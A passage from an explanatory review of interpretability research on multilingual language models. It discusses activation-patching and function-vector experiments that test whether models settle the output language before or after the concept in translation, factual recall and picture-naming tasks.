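The first donor prompt has no output language to infer, yet its latents work as well as the recipient's own up to layer 11. The other three prompts suggest what the last position represents in those layers. According to Dumas and colleagues, the latent at first mostly represents the quotation mark itself, so one from a nearly empty prompt works just as well. From about layer 4 it also represents the mark's role in this layout, which is to show where the answer goes. By layer 5 this representation hardly depends on the symbol, so "@" works too. Shuffling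 the prompt destroys the layout, which leaves no such representation to copy.

They conclude that the early latents contain no information specific to the translation task. The controls support a slightly weaker claim, that the model doesn't need such information in the early latents, because layers 12 onwards can still get the output language from the prompt. If the donor latent weakly encoded Italian as the output language at layer 8 and the recipient's examples later overrode it, the results would look the same. A more direct test would be to patch early latents from a translation prompt into a prompt that doesn't specify an output language.

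### A smaller gap in other models

When Dumas and colleagues repeated the swap in Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 1.5 7B, LEMON in Italian, the answer that appears between the other two, had a lower peak probability than in Llama 2 7B. They take this as a hint that the layers where these models work out the output language and the concept overlap more. They do not list Llama 2 70B among the models with a lower peak.

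A low peak for "limone" weakens the claim that the output language arrives before the concept, since "limone" is the only one of the four answers that shows the language arriving alone. If both arrived in the same layer in every pair, the answer would change directly from 柠檬 to "libro". A small peak means that they still arrive separately in at least some pairs, but "a few layers before" describes Llama 2 and may not hold for the other models.

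Sándor (2025), who was not in the original group, replicated the three stages in Llama 3.1 8B in *Decomposing the activations of Large Language Models*, coursework at a Hungarian university. The donor was German-to-Italian and the recipient French-to-Russian, which makes it less likely that the result depends on Chinese or its script. But the donor's output language was Italian in both studies, so we can't tell from either whether the layers would be the same if the donor's output language were Chinese and the recipient's were Italian.

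### Swapping the concept where the word stands

If the order is right, it should also be possible to produce the missing fourth answer, BOOK in Chinese, by patching somewhere else. Dumas and colleagues moved the patch from the last position to the concept-word position, the last token of "Buch" in the donor prompt and of "citron" in the recipient prompt. Because the last position seems to collect the concept over several layers, they replaced the latent after layer $j$ and after every later layer as well:

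$$h_{\rho_T}^{(k)}(T) = h_{\rho_S}^{(k)}(S) \quad \text{for } k = j, j+1, \ldots, 31$$

Here $\rho_S$ and $\rho_T$ are the positions of the concept words in the two prompts. From layer $j$ on, the last position therefore receives BOOK whenever it attends to the end of the word "citron".

The model wrote BOOK in Chinese with very high probability when the replacement began at any layer from 0 to 15, and LEMON in Chinese when it began later. By then the last position had already received the concept from "citron", so changing the latents there came too late to change the output. This boundary matches where the concept arrived in the first experiment, although this time the patch never touched the last position. *RomanLens* (2025), a study of the role of romanized words inside language models, uses the same set-up with Hindi as the output language. In its example, which swaps ELEPHANT for SUN,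 the boundary also falls after layer 15.

Patching the last position between layers 12 and 16 changes the output language but not the concept, while patching the concept-word position changes the concept. The second patch leaves the output language unchanged even though "Buch" came after five examples with Italian answers. Either the latents at "Buch" contain no information about answering in Italian, or the last position does not use that information.

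The experiment also suggests that the last position in the prompt takes the concept mainly from the French word itself. Several tokens stand between "citron" and the end of the prompt, including the label for Chinese. When the replacement begins at layer 15, LEMON could already have spread to these tokens in earlier layers and reached the last position through them, but the model still writes BOOK. The experiment does not replace the latents at any earlier tokens of the French word, which suggests that the word's last token is the one that matters.

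The information that identifies BOOK is therefore available at the concept-word position by layer 15 at the latest, before it reaches the last position. It is hard to tell from this experiment how much earlier it becomes available. A replacement that begins at layer 3 also covers layers 4 to 31, so its success does not show that the concept exists at layer 3.

A more basic limit is that the result doesn't show whether the latents copied from the donor represent a language-agnostic concept or a German word that the model then translates into Chinese. If the researcher typed "Buch" in place of "citron" in the French-to-Chinese prompt, a capable model would probably still answer 书, even though "Buch" is a German word. Dumas and colleagues treat the result as compatible with both shared and language-specific concepts. To decide between them, they rely on a further experiment that averages the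 latents for a concept over several languages.

### A language or an instruction?

The signal that arrives at layer 12 makes the model answer in Italian, but it could be an instruction, such as "give the Italian word", rather than a representation of Italian itself. Dumas and colleagues suggest that it may be a function vector, a latent that encodes which operation to perform and triggers that operation when moved to another prompt. The patch at layer 12 would then replace an instruction to answer in Chinese with one to answer in Italian.

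The term comes from Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, who looked for the attention heads that tell a model which task its examples demonstrate. An attention head is a component of a layer that moves information from earlier positions to later ones. For each task $t$, such as translating English into French, they averaged the output of each head at the last position over many prompts. They then ran prompts in which they had shuffled the answers among the examples, so that an English word stood next to the wrong French one. In these runs they replaced the output of one head, $a$, with its average $\bar{a}^t$ from the intact prompts and measured how much the probability of the correct answer $y$ rose:

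$$\text{effect}(a) = f(\tilde{p} \mid a := \bar{a}^t)[y] - f(\tilde{p})[y]$$

where $\tilde{p}$ is the shuffled prompt and $f(\tilde{p})[y]$ the probability the model gives to $y$. The heads with the largest effect across all tasks form a set $\mathcal{A}$, with 10 heads in the 28-layer model GPT-J and 20 in Llama 2 7B. The function vector is the sum of their average outputs, $v_t = \sum_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \bar{a}^t$.

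Todd and colleagues added this vector at the last position of prompts that contained no examples. Averaged over six tasks, accuracy rose from 5.5% to 57.5% in GPT-J and from 8.2% to 83.8% in Llama 2 70B. They counted only words the model handled correctly with ten examples, so these figures measure how much of an existing ability the vector can trigger. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports a similar gain for translation with a task vector, which is made from a whole latent instead of selected heads. Accuracy without examples rose from 8.6% to 62.1%.

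Function vectors resemble the early signal in several ways. Todd and colleagues added them about a third of the way through the model, which would be layer 10 or 11 in Llama 2 7B, and found that the effect fell sharply in late layers. A function vector seems to work by triggering later computation, and a language signal that arrives before the concept would have to do the same. The attention heads selected to build function vectors attend mostly to the answers in the examples, which could indicate that the output should be in Italian. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports that effective function vectors tend to be active only at key tokens, such as the colon just before an answer. The quotation mark at the end of the translation prompt has a similar role.

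It is less clear what such a vector contains. The English–French vector of Todd and colleagues did more than translate single words. Given the opening "The word 'daily' means", GPT-J normally continued with "every day", but with the vector it wrote "tous les jours". In another case it wrote the rest of the sentence in French. The vector seems to contain a general tendency towards French as well as a word-translation task.

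Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, separated operation from language more clearly by using tasks other than translation. They built one function vector from English antonym examples and another from French ones, then added each to prompts that mixed English antonyms with English-to-French translations. Without either vector, Llama 3.1 70B favoured the French translation for the query "salty". The English antonym vector raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. The French antonym vector instead raised the probability of the first tokens of French antonyms, two of them by 31 and 27 points. Each function vector therefore carried both the operation and the language of the answer.

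The language part was surprisingly unspecific. Vectors from Spanish examples pushed the models towards French almost as strongly as vectors from French examples. Opiełka and colleagues infer that the vector contains a general signal for translation or a foreign language. The prompt, whose only foreign language was French, would then determine which language the models produce.

Such a general signal cannot explain "limone". The recipient prompt in Dumas and colleagues' swap contains French and Chinese but no Italian, so the copied latent must specify Italian. A complete latent holds more than the summed output of a few heads, and the rest may identify the language. Results from smaller models also suggest this. The push towards French was negligible in the smaller models that Opiełka and colleagues tested, which had 7 and 8 billion parameters, but swapping complete latents changes the output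 language in models of that size.

The result also makes it unlikely that the donor latent encodes "translate from German into Italian" and that the later layers follow this instruction literally. If they did, the model should have difficulty with the French word "citron". It translates the word anyway, so the later layers either receive no information about the input language from the donor or don't use it.

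The experiment doesn't show whether the signal means "Italian" or "translate into Italian", because both prompts are translation tasks. A donor prompt with a different task but Italian answers, such as giving Italian antonyms, would help separate the two. The recipient should still produce "limone" if only the language moved with the latent, but should try to give an Italian antonym if the task moved as well.

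The shuffled prompts used to find function vectors cannot answer this question either. Shuffling breaks the link between each word and its translation, but the answers are all still in French, so the prompt still shows the output language. Heads that only signal that language may therefore contribute little to the score. *Exploring Language-Agnosticity in Function Vectors* (2026) uses the same kind of shuffling for its translation vectors.

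The output-language signal can to some extent be added and removed on its own. Sándor averaged last-position latents over many concepts with the same output language, so that the individual concepts largely cancelled out. Patching in this average redirected the answer to that language. He also subtracted the average for the current output language from a latent and added the average for another. This changed the language of the answer in German-to-Italian and Russian-to-Korean prompts, and he could inject a new concept in the same run. An analysis of the vectors showed no clear separate subspaces for language and concept, but 123 concepts and 13 languages may be too few to reveal them.

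### Fitting the two orders together

The swap and the lens time different events, although they seem to give opposite orders for language and concept. Wendler and colleagues' lens curves track the finished Chinese word, while the swap detects when the answer's language has been fixed as Chinese.

In Llama 2 7B, by about layer 12, the latent at the last position contains an instruction or some other signal to answer in Chinese. Between layers 16 and 20, the concept arrives from the word to be translated. The latent is now close to the English word that the lens shows, and the layers near the end turn the concept into its Chinese form.

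This also explains why the lens shows so little in the first half of the model. It cannot decode the concept at the last position before the concept gets there, and the signal for the output language is probably not readable as words. Todd and colleagues decoded their function vectors directly into tokens. The plural vector gave plural nouns and the past-tense vector gave past-tense verbs, but the English–French vector gave nonsense, even though it produced the correct translation in 44.7% of cases. A new vector built to match only its 100 most probable tokens did so in 4.8% of cases.

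The lens and activation swapping can give different results for the same latent. The lens results suggest that the donor's latent after about layer 18 would probably decode to the English word "book", but copying it into the French-to-Chinese prompt leads to "libro". So the model may already have chosen its output language even when the lens shows an English word. The swap doesn't show whether the model passes through the English word on its way to the Italian one, since the latent could equally well combine an instruction to write Italian with the English word "book" or with a language-neutral concept, BOOK.

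Qian and Scherrer found that newer models determine the output language late, which does not fit this sequence. Their models and prompts differ from those of Dumas and colleagues, whose prompt layout may favour an early output language. Other tasks provide the output language and the concept in other ways. For example, *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* (2024) studies factual recall by copying last-position latents from English runs into other runs.

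## Whether the order holds beyond word translation

When answering a question, a model has to work out the concept itself rather than getting it from the prompt, as it does in word translation. If the output language still appears before the concept in question answering, the order probably reflects how these models work in general and not just the layout of one prompt.

The swap adapts to other tasks as follows:

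1. List what the answer depends on. In word translation, this is the output language and the word to translate.
2. Choose donor and recipient prompts that differ in two of these things, so that every combination leads to a different answer.
3. Keep only pairs where the model answers both prompts correctly without a patch and the possible answers have different spellings.
4. Run the swap at the last position, one layer at a time.

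As in translation, we can tell the order from which of the mixed answers appears. If neither ever appears, language and meaning emerge together, or too close together for the method to separate them.

The first step is the difficult one, because "concept" means something different in each task. In "France's capital is", FRANCE, CAPITAL and PARIS are all concepts, but the prompt expresses only the first two, and the model must retrieve the third. The output language could therefore appear before PARIS but not before CAPITAL. When a model translates a sentence, the counterpart of the concept is the sentence's content, and when it answers a question about a picture, the counterpart is the object in the picture.

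### Three swaps with facts

In *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues applied the swap to facts that consist of a subject (France), a relation (capital) and an object (Paris). The model reads a sentence with the subject and relation and has to supply the object. They tested three models. XGLM (7.5 billion parameters, 32 layers) and EuroLLM (9 billion parameters, 42 layers) are decoder-only. mT5-xl (3.7 billion parameters) has an encoder that reads the sentence and a separate decoder that writes the answer.

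The facts come from mPARAREL, a dataset of facts and sentence templates in 45 languages. The experiment covers English and ten of the others, and includes only facts that a model completed correctly. For EuroLLM this left 2,332 facts in English and 1,680 in Russian, but only 42 in Japanese, so the results describe successful recall in languages the model handles reasonably well. Unlike the translation prompts, these sentences have no worked examples and no label naming the output language. The input and output languages are always the same, because the model has to continue the sentence it is given.

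They used three set-ups, always with an English donor:

| What differs | Donor | Recipient | Answers without a patch (donor; recipient) | Possible mixed answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relation and subject | "The capital of France is" | "The language spoken in Germany is" | Paris; German | Berlin, French |
| Language and subject | "France's capital is" | "La capital de Alemania es" | Paris; Berlín | Berlin, París |
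| Language and relation | "France's capital is" | "El idioma oficial de Francia es" | Paris; francés | París, French |

In the first set-up, patching at successively later layers produced "Berlin" and then "Paris". Neither prompt asks for the capital of Germany. At the layers that give "Berlin", the copied latent must therefore supply CAPITAL but not yet PARIS, and the layers after the patch apply CAPITAL to the recipient prompt's subject, Germany.

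The second set-up is the closest to the translation swap. The recipient is Spanish for "The capital of Germany is", and a patch just before the model retrieves the answer works like this:

1. The donor's latent at "is" contains CAPITAL and something that makes the model answer in English, but not PARIS.
2. The patch puts this latent in place of the one at "es", at the end of the Spanish sentence.
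3. The later layers read "Alemania" and retrieve BERLIN.
4. The model writes "Berlin", the English spelling, without the accent of Spanish "Berlín".

In EuroLLM, this kind of answer appeared for 34% of the Spanish pairs, 64% of the Russian and 76% of the Korean. The opposite mixture, the donor's answer in the recipient's language ("París"), appeared for 5%, 5% and 0.1%. XGLM showed the same imbalance, with 51% against 2% in Russian. Fierro and colleagues excluded names with identical spellings, such as "Asia", but many Spanish names differ from the English ones only by an accent, so the Russian and Korean figures are easier to trust than the Spanish ones.

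Patching somewhat earlier, in the middle layers, usually preserved the Spanish answer, and for some languages made it more probable than without a patch. The English latent seems to contribute CAPITAL in a form that works in a sentence in another language, sometimes better than the recipient's own version.

The third set-up tests whether the relation or the language reaches the last position first. Both sentences are about France, and the two mixed answers are "París" (relation from the donor, language from the recipient) and "French" (the reverse). In EuroLLM, the first kind of answer appeared for 42% of the Spanish pairs and 62% of the Russian pairs, and the second kind for 3% and 9%. The relation therefore reaches the last position before the language does. The pattern did not hold for Vietnamese in EuroLLM or for Ukrainian in XGLM, but neither model was trained on the language in question,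 and there were only about 100 and 35 pairs, respectively.

These prompts also illustrate the difference between information that can be read from a latent and information the model uses. The donor's last token is the English word "is", so its latent contains a clue to English from the first layer. But the model answers in Spanish after a patch in the early middle layers, so an English word at the last position is not enough to make it answer in English.

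Together, the three set-ups indicate that the relation appears first, then the output language, then the answer. Blocking attention from the last position to the subject did the most damage in the later layers, which is further evidence that information about the subject arrives late. This method could not separate the relation from the output language, because both come from the rest of the sentence.

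The order was different in mT5. In 22% of the Spanish pairs, an English donor again made the model name Germany's capital in English. But when both relation and language differed, mixed answers of either kind were rare. The relation arrived at around layers 15 to 21 and the language at around layers 15 to 19, which Fierro and colleagues interpret as roughly the same time. They attribute this to the decoder's access to the encoder's finished output at every layer. In a decoder-only model, the latents at earlier positions are still developing, so the last position may learn to collect each piece of information when it is ready.

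In all ten languages, however, mT5 combined the donor's language with the recipient's relation more often than the reverse, for example in 12% against 2% of the Korean pairs. This could mean that the language comes slightly earlier in mT5, or that mT5 uses a relation copied from an English sentence less easily than the decoder-only models do.

### Does this reverse the translation order?

Fierro and colleagues find that models resolve the relation first and then the language, and they contrast this with Dumas and colleagues' finding that the language comes first. But the relation corresponds more closely to the instruction to translate than to the concept being translated, so the difference need not be a reversal. "Find the capital" and "translate" both specify an operation on another part of the prompt, "Alemania" and "citron" respectively. The concept that the model has to express is BERLIN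 in the first case and LEMON in the second.

The translation swap could not have shown when the operation appears, because both of its prompts asked for a translation. The fair comparison is with the second set-up, where both prompts ask for a capital, and the results match. "Berlin" corresponds to "limone", the recipient's concept in the donor's language, and "París" corresponds to 书, the answer that never dominated. The same order therefore fits both tasks, with the operation first, then the output language, then the answer concept. Fierro and colleagues come close to this view when they describe the latent as a function vector for the operation, to which the model then adds the language.

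Their result does rule out the broader claim that the model settles the output language before any meaning reaches the last position. CAPITAL is itself a meaning that can be translated, and it already narrows the answer to cities. The English version of CAPITAL also works in a Russian or Korean sentence, which is evidence for a shared representation of relations.

However, patching from English donors doesn't establish whether the language precedes the answer in Spanish. Suppose a patch makes the model write "Berlin" in the Spanish sentence. The recipient may already have contained the signal to answer in Spanish at that layer, and the patch erased it. Or the signal for Spanish may normally arrive after the answer, and the signal for English in the copied latent is strong enough to override it. The language precedes the answer in the Spanish run only in the first case. Patching from a Spanish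 donor into an English recipient could distinguish the two. If the model then wrote "Berlín" in an English sentence, the signal for Spanish would have to be in place before the answer.

The translation swap is less exposed to this problem because its donor's output language was Italian. A model trained mostly on English might default to English when a patch disrupts it, but it is unlikely to default to Italian.

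### Whole sentences and a default to English

Qian and Scherrer tested the order on the translation of whole sentences. They mainly used Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers, and repeated the experiments in Qwen3.5 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, which have 32 layers each. They looked for sentences that a model translates well in one direction and badly in another, for example well from Hindi into English but badly from Kashmiri into Chinese. They used the successful run as the donor and the failing run as the recipient. The prompt for each run contains five example translations and ends with the name of the output language and a colon.

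A copied latent could help because it contains the sentence's content or a general signal, such as the output language. To separate these explanations, the researchers compared four interventions. The first copied the latent from a successful translation of the same sentence, and the second copied it from a successful translation of a different sentence. The third used the average latent over all successful translations in that direction. The fourth kept the recipient's latent and added the difference between the average successful and average failing latents. Only the first adds information specific to the sentence, so the copied latent contains the sentence's content once the first intervention does better than the other three.

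When the donor was translating into English and the recipient into another language, patches in Gemma had almost no effect before layer 15. Between layers 15 and 16, all four interventions suddenly moved the output towards the correct English translation. Their gains on chrF++, which measures character and word overlap on a 100-point scale, rose from 6–8 points to 28–32. The matched donor was no better than a donor from a different sentence at layer 16, but it did better at layer 17, with 36.1 against 31.8.

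They confirmed the arrival of content using pairs with the same output language, where a patch cannot switch the language. From layer 17, the matched donor improved the translation by 1.8 points, while a donor from a different sentence made it 2.4 points worse. The effect was much larger on Belebele, a set of multiple-choice questions about short texts. For questions that Gemma answered correctly in one language and wrongly in another, accuracy with the matched donor rose from 22% at layer 16 to 71% at layer 17. With a donor from another question, it stayed near chance (25%). Because every answer is one of four letters, this task shows clearly at which layer the content appears but provides little information about the output language.

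Other output languages took effect later and less often. Most switches between two non-English languages began at layers 22 to 24. A donor translating into Chinese switched 44% of the outputs that should have been in Khmer. But only 12% of outputs switched from Norwegian Nynorsk to Swedish, and 8% from Ukrainian to Russian. Qian and Scherrer conclude that the model first adopts English by default, then acquires the content, and only later settles on the language it will actually use:

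| Model | Switch to English | Content | Specific non-English language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | layer 16 | layer 17 | layer 24 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | layer 18 | layer 19 | layer 28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | layer 13 | layer 14 | layer 24 |

The first two stages are less distinct in Llama, where the switch to English built up over layers 10 to 13 and the matched donor already had a small advantage at layer 13.

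A simpler explanation for the early switch than a default is that the donor prompts specified English as the output language. The requested language may arrive at layer 16 and the content one layer later, just as the concept follows the language in word translation. The case for a default depends on the other languages, which should also have arrived at layer 16 if the position simply received whatever language the prompt specified.

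That case is weaker than it looks from the layer numbers, because for many of these languages the patch rarely worked at any layer. Qian and Scherrer calculated the starting layer only from outputs that switched language, so for pairs such as Ukrainian and Russian it probably describes a small minority of outputs. They also applied the patch only while the model generated the first token. After that, the model could again read the recipient's five examples and the name of its original target language. A patch at layer 16 might make the model begin in Swedish and then return to Norwegian after a word or two, whereas English may be easier to keep up. If so, the late starting layers would mark where a patch becomes strong enough to last for a sentence.

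Logit lens results were consistent with the output language appearing late. In translation from English into Russian, tokens in Cyrillic script had 5–10% of the probability up to layer 23, 38% at layer 24 and 97% at layer 33. But this may show only when the model starts to write Russian words, not when the signal to use Russian arrives.

They then tested whether the two language signals consist of a few sparse autoencoder features. For each pair, they took the difference between the average successful and failing latents and measured how much of it the 50 most relevant features could reproduce. In Gemma, the share was lowest (48%) at layer 15, where the switch to English takes effect, compared with 80% at layer 13 and 54% at layer 16. Adding English features, removing those of the recipient's language, or doing both left the share of English outputs at 0–5%, while using complete latents or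 averages raised it to 76–97%.

For closely related languages, by contrast, 50 features at layers 24 and 25 reproduced 91–95% of the difference, yet no intervention with them changed the output language. Qian and Scherrer infer that a few features can represent a signal clearly without controlling the output at that position. However, patching in the complete latents switched only 6–7% of these outputs, compared with 0–3% without a patch, so the features had almost no effect to reproduce. The comparison also relies on one model, Gemma. The autoencoders reconstructed 90–96% of Gemma's latents but only 45–73% of Qwen's and 26–55% of Llama's.

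Qian and Scherrer state several of these limits. They altered one latent at the last position, one layer at a time, so a failed patch does not show that the model lacks the information. The information may be at other positions or spread over several layers. The sentences were selected with an automatic quality score, which may be less reliable for languages with little training data. They claim that the order recurs across their three models but do not expect the exact layers to match.

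### Answers that appear in English first

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Paths Not Taken*, describe a route in which the model forms the whole answer before it switches to the output language. They tested Llama 3.2 3B, a 28-layer model, on ten kinds of facts, such as a country's main religion or a musician's instrument. Each fact appeared in English, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, French and Spanish. They mostly used the logit lens at the last position.

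For a question about the main religion of Thailand, the English word for the relation, "religion", becomes readable around layer 16. The English answer, "Buddhism", becomes readable around layer 21, and the answer in the language of the prompt replaces it only in the last layers. At layer 16, the English word for the relation ranked first among all tokens in only 43% of English prompts and 33% of prompts in other languages.

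Most of the evidence comes from the model's mistakes. Llama answered 21% of the 2,385 non-English prompts correctly. In 22% of the failures, the correct English answer ranked first at layer 21. The model can apparently retrieve the right answer but fail to express it in the right language, which suggests that retrieval and expression are separate steps.

An intervention supports this. Lu and colleagues averaged the latents over prompts that explicitly asked for a translation, subtracted the average over factual prompts, and added the difference at layer 21 while the model answered factual questions. Among cases with a correct English answer at that layer, the share with a correct final answer rose from 40% to 68%. Because the vector is an average over several languages, it cannot specify the output language, so that information must come from the prompt or already be in the latent.

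They also found signs that the model answers questions in other languages using the components it uses for English. For each kind of fact, they ablated the five attention heads that matter most in English. This hurt performance on non-English prompts that the model had answered correctly but hardly affected those it had answered wrongly. When they restored the original output of one component at a time in a corrupted run, they found that the conversion to the prompt's language depends mainly on the feed-forward networks in layers 22 to 27.

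The English stage is not always visible, though. For about a quarter of the correct final answers (123 of 508), the English answer did not rank first at layer 21. The model may have reached these answers more directly, or the English word may have ranked just below first. The study covers one small model that fails at most of the task, and larger or more multilingual models may rely less on English.

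This evidence does not establish that the output language comes after the concept. The lens curves would look the same if the model computed the relation, then the output language, then the answer, and the late layers needed a few more steps to turn the English-like answer into, say, a Japanese word.

A result from Fierro and colleagues is consistent with such a late conversion. They recorded which part of a layer first produces the final answer at the last position. In English, this was mostly attention, but in most other languages in XGLM and EuroLLM, the feed-forward networks often produced it first. If attention retrieves an answer that is close to English, the feed-forward networks would need to convert it only when the answer must be in another language.

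### Naming shapes in a picture

In all these tasks, the concept starts out as words in some language. Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *How VLMs Plan What's Next* by using pictures. They studied Qwen3-VL-8B, a vision-language model with 36 layers and 32 attention heads per layer. The model saw coloured shapes, had to answer "What shape is the green marker?" in English, German, French or Chinese, and made no errors.

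The researchers looked for attention heads whose outputs change the answer when copied from another run. A group of 32 heads in layers 19 to 34, which they call gaze heads, reads the relevant part of the image. They copied the outputs of these heads from a run with a different picture and a different language. In 82% of cases, the model then named the shape from the other picture. It always answered in the language of its own question.

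A second group, 16 language heads in layers 19 to 35, had the opposite effect. Copying their outputs from the other run made the model name its own shape in that run's language in 95% of cases, and it never named the other run's shape. Copying the outputs of the same number of randomly chosen heads almost never changed the shape or the language.

The gaze heads' combined output for a picture was almost the same when the question was in a different language, with a cosine similarity of 0.95. For two different pictures with questions in the same language, the similarity was 0.50. The lens decoded this output as the shape's English name for every German question and 84% of the French ones, and as its Chinese name for the rest.

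The last feed-forward networks then produce the word. Copying the language heads' outputs while holding the feed-forward networks of layers 33 to 35 at their original values changed the language in only 0.9% of cases. Holding the other attention heads in those layers fixed instead made little difference.

In another test, Gandikota and colleagues took the latent-space direction for an English noun naming something not in the picture, and added it at layer 26 while the model was answering in German, French or Chinese. In 75% of cases, the model wrote the noun in the language of the question. When they added the direction later, after the language heads had acted, the model mostly wrote the English word. The late layers can evidently translate something that looks like an English word, but the model's ordinary route from picture to answer could still avoid English words.

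English seems to be the fallback for some languages. Removing the language heads' outputs turned almost all German answers and 88% of French answers into English. Chinese answers stayed in Chinese, so another part of the model must also keep answers in that language.

The experiment clearly separates concept from language, but it does not establish which arrives first. The two groups of heads occupy nearly the same layers, so the concept and the language could reach the last position in either order. The strongest language head by far is in layer 24. In a related task, where the model names a letter in a picture, a copied latent supplied only where to look in the picture between layers 23 and 29, and supplied the letter from layer 30 onward. The output language may therefore arrive before the concept here. The evidence is weak because the two results come from different tasks and the second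 did not vary the language.

The division into groups also depends on what the model has to recognise. With 16 drawn objects instead of a few plain shapes, copying the outputs of the same gaze heads transferred the object in only 10% of cases. Copying those of a partly different set of 32 heads transferred it in 86%, again without changing the language.

### What could explain the different orders

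| Study | Task | Order at the last position | Donor's output language | What was measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dumas and colleagues | word translation | output language, concept | Italian | first token of the answer |
| Fierro and colleagues (XGLM, EuroLLM) | facts | relation, output language, answer | English | first token of the answer |
| Fierro and colleagues (mT5) | facts | relation and output language together, then answer | English | first token of the answer |
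| Qian and Scherrer | sentence translation | English, content, other output languages | English and others | whole sentence |
| Lu and colleagues | facts | relation, English answer, answer in prompt's language | no swap | words decoded by the lens |
| Gandikota and colleagues | questions about pictures | concept and output language in overlapping layers, word last | English, German, French, Chinese | short answer |

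Much of the disagreement comes from comparing lens results with swap results. The lens measures when the model writes a word in the output language, while the swaps with words and facts measure when the signal to use that language arrives. Lu and colleagues' description of a route from an English answer to the final answer therefore does not contradict the translation order.

The late arrival of non-English languages in Qian and Scherrer is harder to reconcile. Sándor found the original three stages in Llama 3.1 8B, with Italian as the donor's output language, but Qian and Scherrer place non-English languages at layer 24 of the same model. Differences between models therefore cannot explain the late arrival alone, so differences in the task or the measurement must also matter.

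The length of the answer is a likely explanation. In the picture experiments, copying the language heads' outputs at every generated token changed the answer's language in 95% of cases for plain shapes and 88% for drawn objects, whose names often take several tokens. Copying them at the first token alone did so in 91% and 78% of cases. If the effect already weakens over a few tokens, it could weaken much more over a sentence. The quality of the runs also differs, since Qian and Scherrer deliberately chose translations that were going wrong, whereas the swaps with words and facts used material the model handles well.

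Prompt layout probably matters less than it seems, because a language clue early in the prompt doesn't guarantee that the language appears early in the layers. The translation prompts used by Körner et al. and Dumas et al. name both languages next to every word, which could make the output language appear in earlier layers. But the language of a factual sentence is also clear from the first word, and the relation still reaches the last position in an earlier layer than the language does.

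The result for mT5 suggests that the order depends partly on architecture. In a decoder-only model, the output language may appear before the concept because its signal is ready sooner, not because the model needs the language first to process the concept. Word translation in mT5 could test this explanation. If readiness determines the order, the output language and the concept should reach the decoder's last position at about the same layer, because the encoder has finished processing both before the decoder begins.

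## Averaging a concept over languages to test whether it is language-agnostic

The order of arrival and the single-donor patch at the concept-word position don't show whether the model uses a BOOK concept shared by all languages or a German BOOK concept that it still has to translate. To find out, Dumas and colleagues formulated two hypotheses. Under the independence hypothesis, the model works out the output language from the demonstrations, then identifies the concept, and in the last layers turns it into a word in the output language. Under the binding hypothesis, concepts exist only in language-specific versions. The model works out the output language, then the input language and that language's version of the concept, and finally runs a routine specific to that pair of languages.

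Independence requires one routine for each output language, while binding requires one for each ordered pair of languages. For ten languages, that is 10 routines compared with 90. A large model could still have learned many of the pairs separately, so the question has to be tested experimentally.

### What an average contains under each hypothesis

The simplest form of independence is the sum of a concept part and a language part at right angles to each other:

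$$z_{C,\ell} = z_C + z_\ell$$

Here $z_C$ depends only on the concept $C$ and $z_\ell$ only on the input language $\ell$. Averaging the latents for one concept over $k$ input languages gives

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} z_{C,\ell_i} = z_C + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} z_{\ell_i}$$

The concept part is the same in every term, so it survives at full strength, and only the language parts blend.

Suppose a latent has three numbers. In an independent model, the first two identify the concept, with (3, 1) for BOOK and (1, 3) for LEMON. The third identifies the language, with 2 for German and −2 for Spanish. In a bound model, the concept codes are the same for German but swapped for Spanish, with (1, 3) for BOOK and (3, 1) for LEMON.

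| | German | Spanish | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| BOOK, independent | (3, 1, 2) | (3, 1, −2) | (3, 1, 0) |
| LEMON, independent | (1, 3, 2) | (1, 3, −2) | (1, 3, 0) |
| BOOK, bound | (3, 1, 2) | (1, 3, −2) | (2, 2, 0) |
| LEMON, bound | (1, 3, 2) | (3, 1, −2) | (2, 2, 0) |

In the independent model, the average for BOOK still begins with (3, 1), so later layers that read the first two numbers can identify BOOK as before. In the bound model, each latent identifies its concept if the language is given, but the averages for BOOK and LEMON are identical, so later layers cannot use them to determine which word to write. The bound latents also cannot be split into a concept part and a language part. Going from German to Spanish changes BOOK by (−2, 2, −4) and LEMON by (2, −2, −4), so no single change of language fits both.

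### Mean patching

To run this test on Llama 2 7B, Dumas and colleagues extended the patch at the concept-word position from one donor to five:

1. Write five donor prompts for BOOK, with German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian as input languages and Italian, Finnish, Spanish, Russian and Korean as output languages.
2. At every layer, save the latent at the last token of the word for BOOK in each prompt, and average the five.
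3. Run the French-to-Chinese prompt for LEMON, and from layer $j$ onwards replace the latents at the last token of "citron" with these averages.

In symbols, with $\rho_i$ as the position of the word in donor prompt $S_i$ and $\rho_T$ as its position in the recipient prompt $T$,

$$h_{\rho_T}^{(\alpha)}(T) = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} h_{\rho_i}^{(\alpha)}(S_i) \quad \text{for } \alpha = j, \ldots, 31$$

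Starting the replacement at any layer from 0 to 15 made 书 very probable, as it had with the single German-to-Italian donor, but the averages made it even more probable. The averages contained no French, the language of the recipient's demonstrations, so the later layers evidently did not need a French version of the concept.

In the workshop version of the study, Dumas and colleagues had claimed only that averaging does not impair the translation. The independence hypothesis predicts exactly that, because the average of several copies of $z_C$ is $z_C$ and nothing better. To explain the improvement, they compare averaging to a majority vote. In some languages the model may map a word to its concept slightly wrongly, and the other languages outvote the mistake. An error term makes the idea precise:

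$$z_{C,\ell} = z_C + z_\ell + \varepsilon_{C,\ell}$$

If the errors in five languages are independent and of similar size, the error in the average is $1/\sqrt{5}$, or about 45%, of the error in one latent.

In a control consistent with this explanation, averaging over five German-to-Italian donor prompts that differed only in their demonstrations did no better than using a single donor. The German word is the same in all five prompts, so averaging would not cancel an error tied to that word. The control also makes it unlikely that averaging over languages helps merely by smoothing away the influence of particular demonstrations.

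Averaging over languages also raised the probability of the right Chinese word in Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B, Qwen 1.5 7B, Llama 2 70B and Aya 23 8B. This result is more consistent across models than the gap between output language and concept at the last position, which looked smaller in several of them.

### Could bound concepts survive averaging?

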